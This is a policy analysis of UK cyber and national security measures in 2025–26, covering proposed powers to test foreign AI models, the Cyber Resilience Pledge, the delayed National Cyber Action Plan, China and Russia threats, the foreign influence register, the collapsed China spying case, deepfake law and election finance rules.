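Its eventual effect could be large. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a hostile article on the comment site UnHerd, Smith (2026) argued that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. These powers would come through the rules on critical suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as its critical supplier, even if it had only published the model for others to build on.

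Smith made two objections. The first was that the government added the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, which left a single day, 26 October, for serious scrutiny. That complaint is hard to answer because Narayan had promised only two weeks earlier to consider proposals with parliamentarians and technical experts. The promised consultation partly addresses it, but would take place after Parliament had handed over the power.

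The other objection is that regulation might lose Britain access to the best models, which it needs for its own defence. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure is consistent with the worry that heavier rules delay releases. But the British delays happened before the government had any power of this kind, so they must have other causes. A legal right to test models would also strengthen AISI, which depends on the companies' goodwill for access before release. The companies might accept such a right or keep some models out of Britain, depending on how much testing the rules required.

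### The pledge, the letter and the £90 million

The government relies on persuasion for businesses outside the Bill, and Jarvis has been more prominent in this effort than on the Bill itself. In April 2026 he and Kendall wrote an open letter to businesses about AI and cyber attacks, and a week later he announced £90 million for cyber resilience at CYBERUK. At the same conference, the government previewed a Cyber Resilience Pledge, which Kendall launched on 7 July, when Jarvis was at the Ministry of Defence.

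*Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026) lists three commitments for companies that sign the pledge. They will treat cyber security as a board responsibility, following a government code of practice and putting every director through NCSC training. They will also register for Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to signs of attack, and take a "risk-based approach" to requiring Cyber Essentials certificates from their suppliers.

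Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as firewalls, prompt software updates and control over who can log in. A company gets the standard version by assessing itself, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds an independent technical check.

More than 60 organisations had signed at the launch, including Marks & Spencer, Nationwide, Vodafone and Microsoft's British arm. By mid-September the number had passed 140, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). That is quick growth from a low base. The letter that Jarvis and other ministers sent in October 2025 went to the heads of 350 companies. Most of those companies had not signed by mid-September, and some of the signatories came from outside that group.

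The best argument for the pledge is its reach through supply chains. Small companies rarely read government guidance, but they respond when a large customer asks to see a certificate. A few hundred big signatories could therefore change the habits of many thousands of suppliers, including in food, retail and manufacturing, years before anyone enforces the Bill. Kendall called the steps "practical, achievable and proven to make a difference".

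Critics point out that nobody checks whether signatories keep the pledge. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) notes that it has no enforcement mechanism, and that the Co-op, Harrods and Jaguar Land Rover were absent at the launch. The outsourcing company Capita signed despite serious data breaches and a large fine. Its signature is not evidence that it has improved, although its record gives it good reason to do so.

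The wording on suppliers is also looser than the government's publicity suggests. The newsletter says signatories will "Require Cyber Essentials across supply chains", but the risk-based version lets each company decide which suppliers need a certificate. The government has more leverage over its own contractors, yet only 20 of its 39 strategic suppliers had signed when the pledge began. The government could make signing a condition of new contracts.

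Take-up of the certificate itself is rising slowly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counts 61,430 certificates awarded in the year to June 2026, including 15,185 at the Plus level. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an annual increase of 20%. Britain has more than five million businesses, so the total equals about 1% of them. The comparison is a little unfair to the scheme because many of those businesses consist of one person, but it also overstates take-up because a company with a Plus certificate must hold the standard one too and so can be counted twice.

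Cost may be part of the explanation. On 3 November the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount on certification for small and medium-sized businesses. Smaller certified companies can also get free cyber insurance. If the government split the £90 million equally, each business in the country would get about £18, so the money can make a difference only if officials direct it at a small number of them.

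Certification should help against the automated scanning for unpatched software that AI makes easier, the danger Jarvis stressed in April. It offers much less protection against a caller who talks a help desk into resetting an account, as happened at the Co-op.

### The missing National Cyber Action Plan

The National Cyber Action Plan should explain how the compulsory and voluntary measures fit together, and the government describes the pledge as one of its central pillars. On 5 December 2026 the plan had still not appeared. (A plan that the government published in January has a similar name but covers only the public sector's own systems.)

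Martin reports that the government first intended to publish a national cyber strategy by the end of 2025, then renamed it an action plan. It was nearly ready in July when Starmer's resignation stopped the launch. Officials next aimed for mid-November and now aim for 9 December. Baroness Northover, a Liberal Democrat member of the National Resilience Committee, called the absence of a plan "not just frustrating, it is serious". Changes of prime minister and of Security Minister explain the summer delay, but the plan was already late by then. A government spokesperson would not comment on the latest postponement.

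Its commitments on AI are therefore unknown, although the autumn Budget shows where some of the money will go. Besides the £60 million for Cyber Shield, the government set aside £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities. AISI will receive £120 million over four years, and a National Agentic Security Unit will receive £40 million to deal with AI agents that act on their own. The combined funding for AI defence is now larger than the £90 million Jarvis announced for ordinary resilience.

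In the Budget, the government also promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". At present the organisation that suffers an attack usually bears the loss, even when the flaw was in software it had bought. Making software companies pay would give them a direct reason to find and repair flaws before selling a product, and would spare small customers from judging its security themselves. It could also raise prices and discourage volunteers who write free software, depending on whom the law exempted.

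According to people who spoke to Martin, the plan will be organised under the headings of threat, growth and resilience, and its most important part will be a timetable of who must do what and when. Narayan has said it will come with a "national call to action" to every business and organisation.

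## China, Russia and interference in British elections

Jarvis describes Russia as a threat, but China as a source of both threats and opportunities. In April 2025 he told MPs that Russia presented "an acute threat" to national security, citing the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, espionage, arson and cyber attacks (Hansard, *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, 2025). In October he said that China "poses a series of threats", including cyber attacks, spying, political interference and the intimidation of Hongkongers in Britain. He added that China also offered opportunities, as the world's second-largest economy and, with Hong Kong, Britain's third-largest trading partner (Hansard, *Security Update*, 2025).

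By November 2026 Jarvis was also warning about sabotage. MI5's protective security arm had issued an alert that Russia was targeting British companies that supply Ukraine's armed forces. Jarvis called such activity "truly shameful" and arranged a private briefing for the heads of infrastructure companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *CEOs from sensitive sectors receive briefings on Russia threats* (2026). In September, prosecutors had charged a British man with preparing an act of sabotage, allegedly on instructions from someone linked to the GRU Volunteer Corps. The head of MI5 called Russia "aggressor number one" in October, according to Euronews' *Russia remains 'aggressor number one,' UK's MI5 spy agency chief warns* (2026).

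### The foreign influence register

The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began on 1 July 2025, requires people to declare certain work they do for foreign governments and makes it a crime not to. Anyone who tries to influence British politics at the direction of any foreign state must register within 28 days, and most entries are public. An "enhanced tier" covers a much wider range of activities, but only for countries that ministers consider a danger to Britain.

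A consultant paid by a Chinese ministry must register if the work is lobbying MPs, but not if it is surveying British battery factories, because the survey isn't political. A consultant doing the same survey for a Russian ministry would have to register, because Russia is on the enhanced tier.

Jarvis announced Iran's listing in March 2025 and Russia's on 1 April. Russia's listing covers its head of state, government, armed forces, intelligence services, parliaments and courts, and parties the state controls, such as United Russia. In a written answer a year later, the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026), he again named only Russia and Iran. He also declined to give details of registrations beyond those on the public register, so outsiders cannot judge how much the stricter tier has revealed.

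MPs from several parties want China added. Jonathan Hall, then the independent reviewer of terrorism and state threats law, thought there was "quite a strong case" for it. On 26 January 2026 the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy asked Jarvis whether Hall was wrong. Jarvis replied that he had "huge respect" for Hall, that the scheme was new and that the government had other tools (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Another member, Lord Watts, had earlier asked what China would have to do to be listed. Jarvis said he had lost count of his statements on the subject, but did not answer the question.

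### The collapsed spying case

Christopher Cash and Christopher Berry faced charges of spying for China, which both denied. On 15 September 2025 Jarvis told MPs that the Crown Prosecution Service had dropped the case that morning (Hansard's *Official Secrets Act Debate*, 2025).

The charges came under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which covers information that might be useful to "an enemy". Prosecutors therefore needed evidence that China was an enemy at the time of the alleged offences, when the Conservatives were in power. The deputy National Security Adviser, a senior official, gave them a witness statement in December 2023 and two more in 2025. Jarvis told the Commons in October that this evidence had to reflect the policy of the time. He said the Conservatives had called China a "systemic challenge" and later an "epoch-defining challenge", but had not classed it as a threat to national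 security. He also said no minister or adviser had influenced the evidence or the decision to drop the case.

Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, accused the government of trying to please Beijing by withholding what prosecutors needed. She pointed out that the Conservatives' 2021 security review had called China the "biggest state-based threat" to Britain's economic security. She also argued that a recent court ruling in a case about spying for Russia had made such prosecutions easier. Jarvis called her accusations "baseless smears" and quoted her 2024 remark that she had "shied away from calling China a threat".

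*Cock-up or conspiracy?* (2025), published on the legal blog Public Law for Everyone, made a more awkward criticism because it accepted Jarvis's account. It argued that if a single official had settled the evidence without oversight, then ministers had presided over an inadequate system and were responsible for its failure.

The joint committee reported in December 2025. Its chair, Matt Western, told the Commons that it had found nothing to suggest a co-ordinated, high-level effort to collapse the prosecution, but that the process could at points be "best described as shambolic" (Hansard's *Official Secrets Act and Espionage*, 2025). Jarvis stressed that the committee had found no such effort and said the root cause was the outdated Act. Alex Burghart, for the Conservatives, quoted the committee's conclusion that China's activities plainly amounted to "a more general active threat".

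The report supports Jarvis against the charge of political interference. It gives less support to the claim that the law made the prosecution's failure inevitable, since the committee thought China fitted the description that prosecutors had been trying to prove. The UK Government later said the committee had found the allegations of interference "baseless and untrue", words Jarvis had used in the Commons. Western said more cautiously that the inquiry had found no sign of an effort to interfere.

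Parliament replaced the 1911 Act with the National Security Act 2023, but the change came too late for this case. Western warned that the new law might not fully cover low-level spying either. Jarvis said he was not complacent about that risk but that Britain was in a much stronger position.

### Recruitment in Parliament and Chinese technology

On 18 November 2025 MI5 warned MPs, peers and their staff that Chinese intelligence officers were trying to recruit people with access to sensitive information. It named two online profiles that it linked to recruitment on sites such as LinkedIn, according to the UK Government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*. Jarvis told the Commons that the officers often hid behind cover companies and headhunters, and that their targets included economists, consultants and think-tank staff (Hansard's *China Espionage*, 2025). He said China had a "low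 threshold" for what it considered valuable and built a wider picture from small pieces. A researcher who never handles secrets could therefore still be worth approaching.

He announced that he would co-ordinate an action plan against political interference and espionage. He promised an elections bill, a power to act against organisations working for hostile states, longer maximum sentences for election interference, and security briefings for parties and candidates. The government would also spend £170 million on renewing officials' encrypted technology, and £130 million the following year on other defences against states such as China. The two main legal promises led to bills in 2026.

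Jarvis also said that the government had finished removing surveillance equipment from companies subject to China's national intelligence law from its sensitive sites at home and abroad. The worry is that Beijing could compel such a company to help its spies. The Conservatives had begun the removal and welcomed its completion, but Alicia Kearns, their spokesperson, asked about Chinese-made electric buses, which Norway and Denmark had found could be switched off remotely. Tom Tugendhat, a former Security Minister, called Chinese cars "intelligence-gathering platforms on wheels". Jarvis told him that the government was considering such devices carefully. The removal did not cover buses, and the government's later proposal on risky vendors covers only essential services.

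Jarvis attributed a 2021 operation against parliamentarians' emails to Chinese state-affiliated hackers, and said Russia had sent parliamentarians "spear-phishing" messages, which are fakes tailored to one recipient. He described China's hacking as partly commercial and said China had allowed an "offensive cyber-ecosystem" to grow. The NCSC and its allies had publicly linked three technology companies based in China to a worldwide campaign against critical networks.

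Jarvis warned that China was trying to influence universities' independent research, and he promised to help companies protect their intellectual property. He did not mention AI research. MPs raised the case of Sheffield Hallam University, which they said had come under Chinese pressure over research into the forced labour of Uyghurs. Jarvis would not discuss the case while inquiries continued, but said the government had complained to Beijing. He promised a private meeting with vice-chancellors, and in 2026 university leaders received a briefing on foreign interference.

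### Trade with China

Critics attribute the difference in treatment to the government's pursuit of trade and growth. Chris Philp, the shadow Home Secretary, said in April 2025 that the government was so desperate for growth that it put economic links with China before national security. Lord Watts told Jarvis in January 2026 that it seemed "very naive" to expand trade with a country that would spend the proceeds on its armed forces. The week before, the government had approved a large new Chinese embassy in London, and Starmer was about to visit China.

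Jarvis replied that the policy was "the opposite of naive". He said Britain needed China's co-operation on drug trafficking and organised crime as well as trade, and that France and Germany took the same approach. He defended the embassy on security grounds, saying China would reduce its diplomatic sites in London from seven to one. The heads of MI5 and GCHQ had also seen advantages in that. He would not describe the measures to protect against spying from the new building.

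Tugendhat, a Conservative, said that the Chancellor had come back from Beijing with £600 million of investment over five years, which he called "peanuts". Jeremy Wright, also a Conservative, argued that firmness was unlikely to damage trade, because China respects strength. If they are right, the government would lose little trade or investment by putting China on the enhanced tier.

The critics' suspicion is consistent with the legal test. Ministers may list a country if they consider it reasonably necessary to protect Britain's "safety or interests", and Jarvis said in an earlier written answer, the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), that they would consider a broad range of interests, which could include economic ones. The reason might also be practical, since far more British companies and universities deal with Chinese state bodies than with Russian ones, and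 listing China could bring more registrations than officials can handle. Jarvis has offered neither explanation. He says only that decisions rest on evidence about each country, which is hard to test because he won't say what evidence would be enough.

### The Defending Democracy Taskforce

Jarvis leads the Defending Democracy Taskforce, which the previous government set up and he chose to keep. It brings government departments and law enforcement together to protect elections, politicians and democratic institutions from interference. He told MPs in November 2025 that he spent a significant amount of time on it every day.

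The taskforce's known work is mostly advice and co-ordination. It oversaw a review of how foreign states intimidate people living in Britain, considered recommendations from a Speaker's Conference, and ran the security campaigns in Jarvis's action plan. Guidance for elected politicians came out in October 2025, and Jarvis promised more for candidates before the May 2026 elections. The taskforce reviews preparations for the next elections at every meeting, and by January it was working on those due in Northern Ireland in 2027. A separate unit in the Cabinet Office handles election security with the Electoral Commission, which regulates political finance.

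Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy about 1,300 Iranian bots that had posed as Scottish nationalists and stopped posting when Iran's internet went down. When she asked whether the taskforce was removing such foreign propaganda, Jarvis replied that this was a matter for the technology department. Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, did not know whether anyone had used the Online Safety Act against foreign interference.

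In September 2026 Prime Minister Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would create a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. Martin (2026) reports in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the Cabinet Office is leading the early work. Two months after the announcement, the centre's remit was still undefined, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026). The centre could take over some of the taskforce's work, or supply the operational arm that the taskforce lacks.

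### Deepfakes and disinformation

Jarvis's best-known example of a deepfake is the fraud at Arup, which was not political. He has been measured about elections, telling the committee in January that the 2024 general election had not brought the levels of disinformation and interference "that perhaps we might have expected". He said there were reasons for this but did not give them.

Research on that election supports him. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 confirmed cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during the campaign, and found no evidence that such material had meaningfully affected the result. The count leaves out fakes that nobody identified or that spread in private messages. AI tools were also much better by the elections of May 2026, so the count is a poor guide to those elections.

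Some of the evidence offered for a growing threat is weaker. Thornberry told Jarvis that the words "London", "unsafe" and "violent" had appeared on Reddit about 400 times in one year and 400,000 times in a later one. Jarvis agreed that the situation was very challenging. But the increase does not show who wrote the words, or that a foreign state paid for them. Jennion argues in *Disinformation Goes Local* that Russian interference in British politics is becoming more local and more reliant on AI. If so, a national count of viral fakes would miss much of this interference.

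British law has no general ban on political deepfakes, though some break other laws. The Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct that are meant to affect an election result. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to interfere in politics for a foreign power, and the Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with that offence. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could break the 1983 Act whoever made it, but a fake video of the same candidate announcing an unpopular tax might not, since it concerns policy.

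Ministers have refused to go further and ban AI deepfakes of politicians, saying there was no reliable way to tell whether AI had made a piece of content (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). That is a good objection to a law that depends on detecting AI, but a weaker one to a law against faking a politician's words by any means, because a court could compare the video with what the politician really said.

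### Foreign money and the elections bill

British parties may accept substantial donations only from permitted donors, such as people on a UK electoral register and companies that do business in the country. It is difficult to find out whether a permitted donor is passing on someone else's money. Cryptocurrency makes this harder because a payment can be made without going through a bank that has checked the payer's identity.

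In November 2025 Lisa Smart, a Liberal Democrat, asked Jarvis whether the promised elections bill would cover cryptocurrency. He replied that the housing and local government department was responsible for the bill and that he would pass on her point. He and the department then commissioned Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, to review foreign interference. On 25 March 2026 Steve Reed, the minister in charge of the bill, made a statement to MPs on foreign money in politics (Hansard's *Foreign Financial Influence and Interference*, 2026).

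When the Representation of the People Bill reached its report stage in the Commons on 2 September, MPs considered a clause that would treat every donation in cryptoassets as coming from a forbidden donor, so a party could not keep it (Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). The rule would be easy to apply, but it would not stop a donor from selling foreign cryptocurrency and giving the proceeds in pounds.

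Peers were still examining the bill in late November, so its new rules were not yet law. Kambo (2026), in *Loose ends*, reported for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption that the Electoral Commission wanted Parliament to strengthen the bill. The group also saw gaps between the bill and Rycroft's recommendations.

### Powers against hostile state organisations

Jarvis's action plan also promised a legal power like the one ministers use to ban terrorist groups. On 9 June 2026 the government introduced the National Security (State Threats) Bill, which is separate from the National Security Bill intended to carry the ransom payment ban. The State Threats Bill would let the Home Secretary designate organisations that carry out hostile acts for foreign states. Supporting a designated organisation, helping it or taking its money would be a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

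The bill targets states that hire others to act for them. If a foreign intelligence service pays a criminal gang to burn down a synagogue, prosecutors may struggle to prove the link to the state. After designation, they could instead prove that someone had helped the gang or taken its money. The Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026) says that MI5 tracked 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran in the previous year, and that its investigations into state threats rose by 35%. The government sped up the bill after a series of antisemitic attacks. A group called Harakat Ashab al-Yamin had claimed some of them, though police were still investigating.

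Making it an offence to express support for an organisation puts free speech at risk, particularly if ministers designate a body that also has a political role. The risk depends largely on how selective they are. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, decides which organisations to designate, not Jarvis, who became Defence Secretary two days after the bill was introduced.

The government expected the law to take effect as early as July. By 16 November the Home Office was describing the powers as already introduced. In *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026), it credited Hall's recommendation for the powers but did not name any organisation that Mahmood had designated. Rupert Jones, a former judge, succeeded Hall on 23 November and will report to Parliament on how the government uses its state threats laws.
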